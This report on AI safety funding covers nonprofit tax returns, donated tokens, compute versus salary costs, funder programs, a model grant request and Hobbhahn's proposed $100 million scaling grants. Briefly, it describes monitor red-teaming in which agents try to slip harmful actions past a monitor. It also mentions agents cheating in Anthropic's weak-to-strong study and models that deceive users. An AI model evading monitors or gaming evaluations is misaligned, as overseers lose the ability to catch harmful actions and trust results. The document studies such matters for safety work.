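Redwood's figures are harder to interpret because the organization changed. Its total spending fell by more than three-quarters between 2023 and 2024, probably in large part because it no longer ran Constellation. In 2024, pay for three named people came to $728,538, nearly all of the $742,219 salary total. Anyone else who worked on Redwood's research that year must have been a contractor, on another organization's payroll or unpaid. The remaining $2.2 million of spending could include contractors, computing, office costs and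 grants, which ProPublica's summary doesn't separate. The 25 percent salary share therefore doesn't show that Redwood chose to spend the other 75 percent on compute.

METR has only one year of figures. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equaled that year's surplus of $5,404,631, so it started the year with nothing on its own books. Its list of evaluations goes back to March 2023, so another organization's accounts must cover the earlier work. METR's $4.08 million in salaries understates what its staff earned in 2024, because six of the people on its return also received a combined $457,601 from a related organization. The other half of its spending included benefits, contractors, offices and computing, but ProPublica's summary doesn't show how much went to each.

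These returns give almost no evidence that safety organizations have replaced staff with AI labor, because they end in 2024, before coding agents became widely used. The organizations probably used almost all the compute they paid for through 2024 for experiments. Redwood was already spending a ninth of its budget on information technology in 2022, so a large computing bill in a newer return won't by itself show that agents have taken over researchers' work.

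The delay comes partly from the filing rules. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May of the following year to file, and it can extend the deadline to November. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, dated its *Form 990* (2025) November 7, 2025, more than ten months after the end of the year it covers. In August 2026, ProPublica's latest figures for METR were still for 2024.

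Income can change even faster than spending, so an old tax return may describe a much smaller organization. FAR.AI took in $24.3 million in 2024 and spent $8.6 million. It ended the year with $22.5 million in net assets, about two-thirds of it restricted by donors to particular purposes or periods. Redwood took in only $22,060 in 2024 and spent money it had raised earlier. An estimate of either organization's research spending based on its income would be off by millions of dollars.

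More recent evidence suggests that spending on AI labor has grown, but doesn't show what it replaced. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about early 2026, and the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that the true gain may be smaller. Workers who believe this have a reason to use more agents, but the survey doesn't measure how much their employers spend or whether those employers hire fewer people.

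For now, the director can use the returns to judge whether her experiment budget is unusual. To judge her spending on AI labor, she would do better to ask a few directors of similar groups what they spent on tokens over the past three months and how many people used them.

### Donated tokens that never appear as spending

Even an up-to-date tax return would understate some organizations' use of AI labor. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI donate the tokens that METR uses for both experiments and AI labor. Form 990 generally excludes donated services and the free use of facilities from both income and spending. If METR treats donated tokens this way, an engineer could use a million dollars' worth without changing the totals on its return.

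AI companies may donate many of the tokens used in METR's published tests. METR's homepage lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. A partnership doesn't necessarily mean that the company donated every token.

If one run cost $100 at list prices, testing a new model with about 1,000 runs would use $100,000 of tokens. Testing four models a year would cost $400,000, nearly 5 percent of METR's 2024 spending, not counting the engineers' own use of agents.

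FAR.AI, by contrast, charges market rates where practical when it advises companies that develop AI, partly to avoid subsidizing them. It reported $429,091 in earned revenue for 2024 on its return, which may include other income. Work for an AI company can therefore appear as income in FAR.AI's accounts, while similar work at METR doesn't appear in its totals.

Donated tokens can make an organization's use of AI labor appear to fall while it is growing. If the example nonprofit used $300,000 of donated tokens instead of buying its usual $80,000 worth, its accounts would show no spending on AI labor, though its use would have nearly quadrupled.

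Accounting rules may require an organization's audited accounts to include the value of some gifts that Form 990 omits. The form's Schedule D reconciles the two totals and has a line for donated services and facilities. FAR.AI's spending was exactly $8,602,996 in both its audited accounts and its Form 990, so the audited accounts included no such expense. FAR.AI may still have received free credits, because organizations may not recognize or value them.

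The best record is the organization's own usage log. The director can multiply the tokens in it by the list price and report the result next to her cash spending. She should not add this figure to her budget, because it will overstate what the tokens are worth to her if she would have used fewer at full price.

### What a doctoral student's cost would buy

University groups often choose between another doctoral student, GPU time and agent subscriptions. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $90,000 a year for a student and $2.50 an hour for GPU time. It doesn't include indirect costs on GPUs or agents.

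| Purchase | Annual cost | Compared with one student |
|---|---|---|
| One doctoral student, including tuition and indirect costs | $90,000 | 1 |
| Eight rented GPUs, running all year | $175,200 | 1.9 |
| The same eight GPUs, running 40% of the time | $70,080 | 0.8 |
| One agent subscription at $200 a month | $2,400 | 0.03 |
| Agent use at OpenAI's median in April 2026, about $50 a day | $11,500 | 0.13 |
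| Agent use at OpenAI's median in October 2026, about $2,400 a day | $552,000 | 6.1 |

One student costs as much per year as 36,000 GPU-hours, or about four GPUs running all year. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the lab would use the GPUs. A lab that trains models only before paper deadlines could rent eight GPUs for a few weeks for far less than the cost of a student. Running those eight GPUs all year would cost nearly twice as much as the student.

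Indirect costs can change the comparison between renting and buying GPUs. On US federal grants, universities typically don't charge them on large equipment purchases but often do on cloud services. At a rate of 55 percent, the $175,200 rental would cost the grant $271,560. A lab that expects to use GPUs heavily for several years should therefore ask about both prices before choosing to rent. A lab that buys also needs space for the server, electricity and someone to maintain it.

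The agent rows vary much more than the GPU rows. A $200 subscription adds less than 3 percent to the lab's cost of supporting a student, so the lab head has little reason to treat subscriptions as an alternative to students. But at OpenAI's October median, a student's agents would cost six times as much as the student, which few labs could justify unless a company donated the tokens.

Shared computers can also reduce what a lab has to buy. In the United States, the National Science Foundation leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which grants researchers computing time instead of cash. In Britain, researchers can apply for time on national machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. A lab that receives this time will appear to spend very little on experiments, just as METR may appear to spend little on tokens. If the lab prices its GPU-hours at $2.50 each, it can compare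 its spending with that of a nonprofit that pays for cloud computing.

GPU time on a shared machine is a poor substitute for AI labor. A lab can use it to train models or run open models as agents, but normally can't use it to pay for a commercial model through an API. Labs also have to apply for the time, and their jobs wait in a queue. A student who needs results before a conference deadline may have to rent GPUs even though the lab has unused hours on the shared machine.

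### OpenAI's agent spending and the capital share

Frontier AI companies use much more compute per researcher than the nonprofits in these returns. FAR.AI spent $87,500 per employee on information technology in 2024, including all the computing it paid for in its experiments. That is less than a sixth of the median OpenAI researcher's agent use at the October 2026 rate.

If an OpenAI researcher costs $500,000 a year in salary, stock and other expenses, the median researcher's agents would use roughly $1.10 of AI labor for every dollar of that cost. At $1 million, the figure would be 55 cents. Both figures overstate spending on AI labor because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but they also leave out all the compute it uses to train models and run experiments. They are too uncertain for a nonprofit to use as a target.

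Chan and colleagues propose a simple measure that would make such comparisons easier, the capital share of AI research spending:

Capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

R&D spending includes labor, compute and other costs, and Chan and colleagues expect the share that doesn't go to labor to rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. They consider this share easy to calculate because companies already track these costs, and suggest that governments could collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. They rate the measure as moderately sensitive because it would show how a company divides its research money but not what it has discovered.

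They also warn that the share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste. Tracking how compute is divided between training, experiments and internal use of models would help separate these causes. A stable headcount would not prove that little had changed, either. A company could automate a lot of work and keep hiring, because researchers may become more valuable while some tasks still need them.

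The same measure can be misleading for a small nonprofit. The table starts with the example nonprofit's current budget, and the uncommitted $220,000 stays unspent in every case. The last column counts donated tokens at list price in both AI labor and total spending.

| Change | Capital share | AI labor share, including donations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| GPU prices rise by half | 18.1% | 2.7% |
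| A company donates $300,000 of tokens, replacing the $80,000 purchase | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| One researcher leaves, and the nonprofit spends the $220,000 on AI labor | 21.6% | 10.8% |

The capital share goes up when GPU prices rise, even though no work has been automated, and goes down when a company donates tokens, even though agents are doing far more of the work. The last row is the only one where a higher capital share means that the nonprofit has traded a person for AI labor.

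A safety organization that wants to publish useful figures should therefore report experiment compute and AI labor separately, along with the list-price value of donated tokens, contractor fees for research, and the average number of full-time staff during the year. A bookkeeper could collect these figures each quarter from invoices, payroll and usage logs, long before the tax return is due.

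## Asking for compute money and deciding whether to grant it

The director of the example nonprofit can shift money between staff and agents only as far as her funders allow. Some grants pay only for compute, some add donated credits to cash, and others let the applicant decide how to split the money.

### What funders pay for

In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It offered grants for single projects, new academic labs and whole organizations. It also offered grants for research expenses alone, such as model APIs, cloud computing and human-generated data, and expected to decide some of these faster than the rest. The form for these expense grants had no lines for salaries or travel, so a director who hadn't yet decided between hiring someone and using AI agents needed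 a different kind of grant.

Coefficient Giving has since urged strong grantees to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The post doesn't present either as a substitute for the other. The funder has had less reason to choose between them, because its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened the same month as the post, its staff describe top talent as the bottleneck to progress.

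Coefficient Giving also makes large grants for compute alone. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy compute. That is about $863,000 a year, enough to rent 345,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each or employ nearly four researchers at the example nonprofit's loaded cost.

The most direct advice on the trade comes from *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a funding call from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The call, which closed on October 31, 2026, gives priority to projects in which AI does most of the work. One criterion is that applicants put resources and compute into automating their workflows instead of requesting large team budgets. But the typical grant, at most $100,000, wouldn't pay for one researcher for a year at the example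 nonprofit, so the advice applies to very small teams. Foresight doesn't suggest a ratio of compute to salaries or a way to check that the automation worked.

As of December 2026, none of the other funders described here had published a rule for when compute should replace a salary. Some applicants have made the choice themselves. A group building tools to automate safety research told donors on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, that it would use most of its minimum funding goal for compute.

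Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, offers compute as well as cash. Its 2026 call for proposals also offered API credits from frontier model companies and help from software engineers, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), an AI-written notice on an effective altruism website.

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers a similar combination. The institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. Its staff then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets, which gave both sides a chance to correct a poor split before the award. The 60 winners shared about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million of the total, describes the compute as optional.

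The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023, is smaller. It is now run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, but contains no guidance on compute. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

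Small grants go mostly to individuals. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000, averaging about $650. Most paid for compute and API credits. BlueDot looks for work already in progress, a specific cost that is holding it back, and a reason to believe the work matters. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports many individuals, has paid for stipends and compute in the same grant.

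Fellowships can be much more generous with compute. Anthropic advertised its 2026 Fellows Program as offering each fellow $3,850 a week in pay and about $15,000 a month for compute, so the compute budget was nearly as large as the pay. AI companies' programs for outside researchers usually give credits instead of cash. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but researchers can spend them only on Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models.

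| Program | Size of grant | What the recipient gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | Cash, for a whole project or for research expenses alone | April 15, 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Cash, compute, engineering help and API credits | May 17, 2026 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 round | £50,000 to £1 million | Cash, with cloud computing and API credits available | Closed |
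| Foresight Institute, AI Nodes | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 | Any of cash, compute and office space | October 31, 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $10,000 | Cash for a specific cost | None given |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 | Credits only | None given |

Most of the larger programs had closed by December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had planned another round of its Alignment Project for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program that year as unlikely.

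Token prices can change a lot while a funder considers an application. Foresight takes about three months after its deadline to review applications, while BlueDot aims to decide in about five working days. An applicant should therefore state how many attempts or GPU-hours she needs as well as the dollar amount.

### Cash, credits and shared clusters

Cash is the most useful form of support because the recipient can spend it on whatever the work needs. Suppose a lab that had planned to spend $15,000 on a fine-tuning service receives $50,000 of credits for it. The credits free $15,000 of cash, but the lab wouldn't have bought the other $35,000 of credits at full price. If it values those at 30 cents on the dollar, the whole gift is worth $25,500 to the lab, which should prefer a $30,000 check.

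An AI company may still be right to offer credits, since serving a researcher usually costs it less than the list price. A foundation that already has cash gets that advantage only if it can buy credits at a discount. At 30 percent off, $70,000 would buy $100,000 of credits. That would help a grantee who planned to use that provider enough, but one who needed a research engineer would be better off with the $70,000 in cash.

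Credits can also become unavailable just when cash becomes scarce. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how the field would cope if the valuation or revenue of the leading AI companies fell by about 80 percent within two years. He suspects several major safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. A group that relied on those donors for salaries and on AI companies for tokens could lose both at once.

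Funders can also pay for shared clusters. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* records an earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $1,443,540 over three years. The grant paid Hofvarpnir Studios to create and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use.

Sharing a cluster helps when one lab would leave its GPUs idle. Suppose a cluster costs $1.50 for every GPU-hour it can supply, including staff and electricity, and renting costs $2.50 per GPU-hour. If one lab uses 40 percent of the cluster's hours, each hour used costs $3.75, but this falls to $1.88 if two such labs share it. At these prices, the cluster is cheaper than renting once researchers use more than 60 percent of its capacity, although they may wait longer for a turn as it fills up.

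*Just Compute* suggests applying this idea to the whole field through a charity that would buy advanced chips and give academics and nonprofits time on them. The charity would seek billions of dollars from donors, who could earmark gifts for particular kinds of research. The proposal is also meant to slow the leading AI companies by taking up chips they would otherwise use, but the charity would probably need an enormous share of the world's supply to do that.

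A commenter asked why one organization should buy chips, run a data center and vet applicants. They also asked why researchers would prefer credits on its machines to dollars, which they could spend on any cloud or on something other than compute. The author conceded that running a data center would probably involve too much overhead but wasn't worried that academics would rather spend the money on something else. The author thought the benefits would come from specialized administration and a clear message to donors.

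Other commenters discussed whether donors would accept a mix of projects when they could fund their favorites directly. One answer was that most major donors lack the time or expertise to assess research themselves. That is a good reason to have an expert intermediary, but the intermediary could give out cash.

The strongest argument for owning the chips is that GPU time may become much more valuable if AI learns to do good research. Physical GPUs would keep supplying hours, while credits worth a fixed number of dollars would buy fewer of them. A charity that bought chips for this reason would be investing in future compute, and would bear the loss if newer chips made its own obsolete. The commenter's objection is hard to answer for a researcher who needs compute this year, because a cash grant does at least as much for her unless the charity can supply compute below the market price or attract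 donors who wouldn't otherwise give.

### How university rules change the price of each choice

A university lab head also has to consider the indirect costs her university will charge. On US federal grants, universities usually charge them on stipends, API bills and cloud services, but not on tuition or large equipment. Some also exempt cloud computing, so she should ask before she writes the budget.

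Private funders often set their own limits on indirect costs. Open Philanthropy capped them at 10 percent of direct costs in its 2025 call, and Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has the same limit. Open Philanthropy was also willing to consider structuring a grant as a gift if the university charged no overhead on gifts.

Suppose a lab receives $150,000. A doctoral student costs $45,000 a year in stipend and benefits and $20,000 in tuition. With indirect costs of 55 percent on the stipend and benefits, the student costs the grant $89,750 a year, which was rounded to $90,000 earlier. The table shows what the lab could buy if it spent the whole award on one thing.

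| Terms of the award | Cloud computing or API use | GPU servers | Years of a doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% indirect costs, with equipment and tuition exempt | $96,800 | $150,000 | 1.7 |
| 10% indirect costs on everything | $136,400 | $136,400 | 2.1 |
| Gift with no overhead | $150,000 | $150,000 | 2.3 |

The funding terms affect how much compute a group can get by giving up a student, as well as the total. With a gift, giving up one year of a student frees $65,000 for either cloud computing or a server. Under the 55 percent rate, it frees $89,750 for a server but only $57,900 for cloud computing, because the university takes the rest. The rules therefore favor buying hardware over hiring a student, and hiring a student over renting GPUs or paying for agents, regardless of how useful each option would be to the research.

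At $250 an attempt, the $150,000 would also pay for 387 agent attempts under the 55 percent rate and 600 as a gift. A program officer comparing a university's proposal with a nonprofit's should look at the number of attempts, since the same award can pay for over 50 percent more at one institution than at the other.

Moving money after the award can be hard. On larger grants, a federal agency may require a university to get approval before it moves more than a tenth of the budget between categories such as salaries and supplies. A lab head who expects agents to improve during a three-year grant should ask in the proposal for permission to move money between salaries and compute in either direction. She may want more compute as the agents improve, or she may find that she has bought more agent work than her students can check.

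Some funders pay outside organizations to help university groups get around administrative limits. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps academic safety researchers, $70,000 to expand such a program. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* describes its services as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. A lab that can't easily buy agent subscriptions could ask whether such an organization can buy them.

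### Do compute requests escape scrutiny?

In *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author worries that safety researchers spend large sums on experiments without asking whether the results could reduce risk from AI. Because effective altruism seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good, the author compares a $5,000 or $10,000 experiment with what a charity that saves lives could do with the same money. The author argues that an organization usually considers whether it needs a position before advertising it, while an individual experiment may get little or no review.

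Commenters replied that the sums in the post were small compared with one researcher's yearly salary. One thought it very unlikely that needing $10,000 of compute would make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth doing, because the people usually cost far more. At the example nonprofit, $10,000 is less than 5 percent of a researcher's loaded cost, so it is unlikely to change the decision on a project that is worth a year of that person's time.

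The author answered that spending under some of the budgets being discussed could exceed a high yearly salary within a month, or even days. Spending by the heaviest users of agents supports the claim about a month. OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile exceeded $7,000 a day in August 2026, and at $7,000 a day, agent use would pass a $160,000 salary in 23 working days. Small experiments also add up. If each of the nonprofit's six researchers ran one $8,000 experiment a month, the organization would spend $576,000 a year without anyone having approved the total, which is more than the loaded cost of two and a half researchers.

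Another commenter would give very little additional philanthropic money to experiments of any size, arguing that AI companies already run many of them and that experiments can't address the "sharp left turn", a hypothesized point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond what its safety training covers. The argument also applies to hiring staff to run experiments, but it applies less to AI labor for policy work or theory.

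Reviewing every request closely would cost too much. Two hours of a program officer's time at $120 an hour would add more than a third to the cost of a $650 grant. Reviewers are also scarce. FAR.AI, which received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers, explains on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only people nominated by experts because it had limited capacity to evaluate candidates.

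A director can review the total instead. She could let each researcher spend up to $2,000 a month without asking, require a paragraph of explanation for a larger experiment, and review a request that would exceed a quarter of a salary over the year as carefully as a new position. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but they should cover tokens and GPU time together so that a researcher can't stay under separate limits while spending heavily on both.

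### A model justification for $150,000 of agent use

The example nonprofit could ask for agents to build tests of whether language models hide their own mistakes. The pilot results and costs below are invented. A request might read as follows:

> The applicant requests $150,000 over 12 months for 600 attempts by coding agents to build deception tests. Each attempt uses $170 of tokens, at the provider's current list price, and $80 of GPU time, for a total of $102,000 for AI labor and $48,000 for experiment compute. The applicant's lie detector works on the 30 kinds of situation it was trained on but often fails on new ones. To find out why, its researchers need at least 120 more tests, so that they can train on some and hold others back. In a pilot, agents made 80 attempts, and two researchers accepted 24 of the results (30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 41 percent).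 The applicant therefore expects about 180 accepted tests from 600 attempts, and at least about 125. The attached log covers all 80 pilot attempts, including the failures. Each attempt took 1.5 hours of staff time, including writing instructions. The same two researchers will each set aside ten hours a week for 46 weeks. General support pays for this time, which is worth $108,000. With staff time included, each accepted test should cost about $1,430, compared with $2,480 for one that a researcher built by hand in 20 hours. The two researchers will stop reviewing other agent work for the year, and the applicant will spend $20,000 less of its own money on tokens. The same $150,000 would pay a new researcher for about eight months. After three months of learning the applicant's methods, that person could build about 40 tests. The agents should add about 135, after subtracting the 45 that the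 two reviewers could have built themselves in the same hours. The applicant asks for $50,000 first, for 200 attempts. If reviewers accept fewer than 40 of the results, it will stop and return what remains. If token prices fall, it will return the savings or ask to spend them on reviewers' time.

The pilot is the most important part of the request because most of the other figures depend on it. It would cost $20,000 for tokens and GPU time, plus $14,400 of staff time. A $10,000 rapid grant would cover 40 attempts. If reviewers accepted 12 of those, the confidence interval for the acceptance rate would run from 18 to 45 percent. The low end is just above 17 percent, the rate at which agents and a researcher cost the same.

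The stopping rule protects the funder without putting a good project at much risk. If the true acceptance rate were 30 percent, the nonprofit would have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting fewer than 40 accepted results from 200 attempts. If the rate were 15 percent, the project would have about a 3 or 4 percent chance of continuing. Foresight similarly makes later payments on larger or longer grants depend on progress.

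### Questions for the program officer

The request is specific enough for a program officer to check. She could ask:

1. Can I see five accepted tests and five rejected ones, chosen at random from the log? An outside researcher could grade them in a day without knowing which were which.
2. What do you need 180 tests for, if 120 would answer the research question? The nonprofit might reply that the extra tests protect against a low acceptance rate. It could then agree to stop when it has enough.
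3. What will the two researchers stop doing? The reduced token budget shows that they will give up other agent work, but not what that work was worth.
4. Have you asked the model's developer for credits? If it would donate the tokens, the grant could shrink to $48,000 or pay for more staff time.
5. What will you do if the agents stop early? In Kirgis and colleagues' test, both agents finished before using half of their API credit.
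6. How would you spend $150,000 of general support? If the applicant would hire someone, the program officer should ask why the request is for agents.
7. How much of the award will go to overhead?

An honest answer to the sixth question is more useful than another table of costs, but applicants will answer honestly only if they don't expect to lose the grant by admitting that they would rather hire. A program officer can reassure them by stating in the call for proposals that they may request the same sum for a person, for agents or for both.

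She should ask similar questions about a request for a $150,000 salary. The applicant should be able to explain what the new researcher will produce, who will supervise them, what their experiments will cost and what happens to the position when the grant ends. A pilot is harder to run with a person than with an agent, though a paid work trial can supply some of the same evidence. If only the agent request must meet a numerical test, the nonprofit may ask for whichever option is easier to justify.

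## Grants of $100 million for AI labor, and the case for waiting

In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, argued for compute grants hundreds of times larger than that $150,000 request. Writing in a personal capacity in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he urged funders to openly seek projects able to turn $100 million or more of compute into safety research. He wants funders to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on safety over the next two to three years because he takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI will arrive within a few years. Better salaries and faster hiring would use some of that money, but he doubts they could use enough of it in time. He sees AI labor as the obvious way to spend the rest.

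### From $5 million to $108 million

Hobbhahn proposes a scaling grant, in which each larger payment depends on evidence from the one before:

1. An organization describes a research pipeline, a series of steps that agents can repeat at any scale. The funder pays perhaps $5 million for a year, and the two agree on what evidence would justify more.
2. If the evidence convinces both of them, the funder pays $14 million and they set a new milestone.
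3. If the extra spending still improves safety, the funder pays $108 million. This could happen only a few months after the second payment.

The organization must then publish enough detail for others to benefit, for instance by releasing the whole pipeline. It might also help AI companies adopt the method, join one of them, start a business around it or try to spend $1 billion.

The dollar amounts in the table are Hobbhahn's illustrations. The last two columns apply the example nonprofit's loaded cost of $220,000 per person to his figures for salaries and overhead.

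| Payment | Salaries and overhead | Share of payment | Compute | Staff it could employ | Compute per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | 40% | $3 million | 9 | $330,000 |
| $14 million | $4 million | 29% | $10 million | 18 | $550,000 |
| $108 million | $8 million | 7% | $100 million | 36 | $2,750,000 |

The staff budget quadruples while the compute budget grows 33-fold. Hobbhahn's compute budget covers fine-tuning and GPU rental as well as API bills, so part of it pays for experiments. Even so, the second payment would give each person about as much as the median OpenAI researcher's agents used at the October 2026 rate, and the third would give them five times as much.

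Thirty-six people couldn't review that much work in the way the example nonprofit does. At $100 an attempt, $100 million buys a million attempts, which would take two million hours to review at two hours each. The staff would work about 66,000 hours a year, enough to review 3 percent of the attempts. Software would have to reliably check the other 97 percent, so a scaling grant suits only work that a computer can mostly check.

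This helps explain why Hobbhahn puts monitoring first. A monitor watches an AI agent for signs of harmful behavior. One set of agents can try to get harmful actions past the monitor while another set improves it, and researchers can score both sides by the share of those actions it catches. They can also produce millions of transcripts to train and test the monitor. Apollo Research is building a product around monitoring, so Hobbhahn has a commercial interest in the area he ranks highest.

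He is also hopeful about agents that search other models for misbehavior, if someone can make the test situations more realistic and varied. He is less sure how to scale evaluations of what a model tends to do, because people have to judge whether each test is valid. Automating conceptual research would be most valuable, but he found models surprisingly poor at it in 2025. They seemed to give any answer they could instead of looking for a good one, and he expected many grants in this area to fail early. His ranking fits the later experiments, in which agents beat researchers on scored problems but wrote papers on open-ended problems that were rejected.

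### When the funder should stop

Hobbhahn calls the evidence required for the next payment the scaling condition. By default, it is a plot of a safety proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands for safety value, against money spent on the pipeline. His example of a proxy is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned "features" (internal representations of concepts) that a pipeline finds in a model and that an expert agrees are serious and varied. A milestone for the second payment might be four more points on the plot with little or no sign of diminishing returns.

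In this invented example, a pipeline searches a model for distinct ways it deceives users. Agents report what they find, and outside experts decide which findings are real and new. The first two rows cover the $3 million of compute in the first payment, and the other four cover the $10 million in the second.

| Total spent on compute | Failures reported | Failures confirmed | Cost of each extra confirmed failure |
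|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50 | 40 | $25,000 |
| $3 million | 150 | 112 | $27,800 |
| $5 million | 250 | 176 | $31,300 |
| $7 million | 350 | 220 | $45,500 |
| $10 million | 500 | 250 | $100,000 |
| $13 million | 650 | 265 | $200,000 |

The confirmed failures show that the agents are increasingly describing the same problems in new words. If the funder plotted only reported failures, it would miss this, see a straight line, and pay the $108 million. Checking all 650 reports at two hours each would cost about $156,000, or 1 percent of the compute spending.

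To know when to stop, the funder also needs a price to compare with the last column. If researchers working by hand can find a new failure for $60,000, the funder should stop the pipeline at $7 million. The average cost doesn't show this, because it is still only $49,000 after $13 million. The last $6 million of compute was a bad purchase, and the funder could have saved most of that money by releasing the second payment in installments, one after each new point on the plot.

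At the rate in the last row, AI labor would find about 500 more failures for another $100 million, while researchers could find nearly 1,700 for the same money. The funder probably couldn't hire that many researchers quickly, which is why Hobbhahn wants scaling grants. The funder could still pay for a different pipeline or save the money until a better model is available.

Most pipelines would presumably stop early, so the 7 percent staff share applies only to the rare success. If a funder made 20 first payments, five second payments and one third payment, it would spend $278 million, of which $68 million, or 24 percent, would go to salaries and overhead. The staff share is higher in this case because the funder has to pay many teams to find one pipeline worth scaling.

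### Doubts about the proposal

When a grantee's next $14 million depends on a metric, the grantee has a reason to raise it even if safety doesn't improve. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Hobbhahn concedes that this may happen to his proxies. He would look for more robust ones, and if grantees gamed every proxy, he would count that as useful negative evidence and probably end the program.

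That reply holds only if somebody notices the gaming, which is hard when agents cheat in unexpected ways, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. The funder needs a hidden test, run by someone whose income doesn't depend on the result.

A proxy can also measure the wrong thing even if no one games it. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post doubted the example of misaligned features, because a well-behaved model also has to recognize bad behavior and would presumably have features for it. Counting such features might then measure a model's ability to recognize deception rather than its tendency to deceive. The same commenter argued that $100 million is such a large part of the money for reducing catastrophic risk from AI that success on the proxy should mean solving a substantial part of the problem. A funder could get closer to that standard by planting known faults in some models and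 measuring what share of the faults a pipeline finds.

Another commenter agreed that the field needs money on this scale but disliked that each organization would work separately to improve its own metric. They thought small teams would get further by collaborating openly with academics, companies and independent researchers. Hobbhahn's publication rule partly addresses this concern, but groups would share only after the $100 million, when several may already have paid to learn the same lesson. Funders could require grantees to share failed methods after the first payment, while keeping the hidden tests secret.

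Work on automated research may also speed up AI capabilities. Hobbhahn says that training models to handle vague questions in conceptual research could help AI companies with their own vague questions. But he argues that someone will have to do the work anyway, since most companies' plans for making advanced AI safe depend on automated research. He also expects some gains to be specific to safety, much as specialized cybersecurity training adds to what a good coding agent can already do.

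The first reply only weakly supports a grant, because a charity's money adds less if companies will do the work regardless. The second is more persuasive, but neither Hobbhahn nor anyone else has measured how large the safety-specific gains are. He wants grantees to be careful about what they publish and to shut down a project if it helps capabilities more than safety. That caution about publishing conflicts with his rule that grantees must publish in all cases, so a funder would have to settle who decides what stays private before making the first payment.

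Some people told Hobbhahn that funders should first work out which research areas suit such grants. He thinks a public offer would lead people to work that out. Founders who could run such projects have other good options, and the cautious grants they have seen give them no reason to think a funder would consider $100 million.

No funder appears to have announced a scaling grant of this kind. The nearest public example is the $2.6 million for compute at Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab, which covers three years and is less than the compute portion of Hobbhahn's first payment. Hobbhahn's third payment would be nearly three times the $40 million that funders planned for all of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025.

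### Where the money would come from

The sums Hobbhahn discusses are conceivable because many people expect donations to AI safety to grow greatly. One commentator estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, and that giving had recently grown about 60 percent a year. At that rate, annual giving would reach $6.6 billion in 2029. A $108 million grant would be 7 percent of the 2026 total but less than 2 percent of the 2029 total.

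The commentator is probably Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches how donors concerned with the long-term future should spend their money. He estimates that the total money ever available for AI safety philanthropy will exceed $100 billion in today's terms. Another estimate is about $40 billion.

Most of the expected money is in shares of Anthropic, whose founders and early staff include many people who have promised to donate. The commentator's rough calculation multiplies each group's share of the company by the part of it he expects to go to good safety work:

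| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part going to good safety work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The total is 7.5 percent, which he lowers to 7. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that would be $70 billion. He tells readers not to defer to these guesses, and the total depends heavily on the one in the middle row. He estimates that staff have pledged to donate about 65 percent of their shares but expects only 14 percent to be donated well. If only 5 percent were, the total would fall by nearly a third. Another commenter expects Anthropic's shareholders to pay mostly for the kinds of research that AI companies already do.

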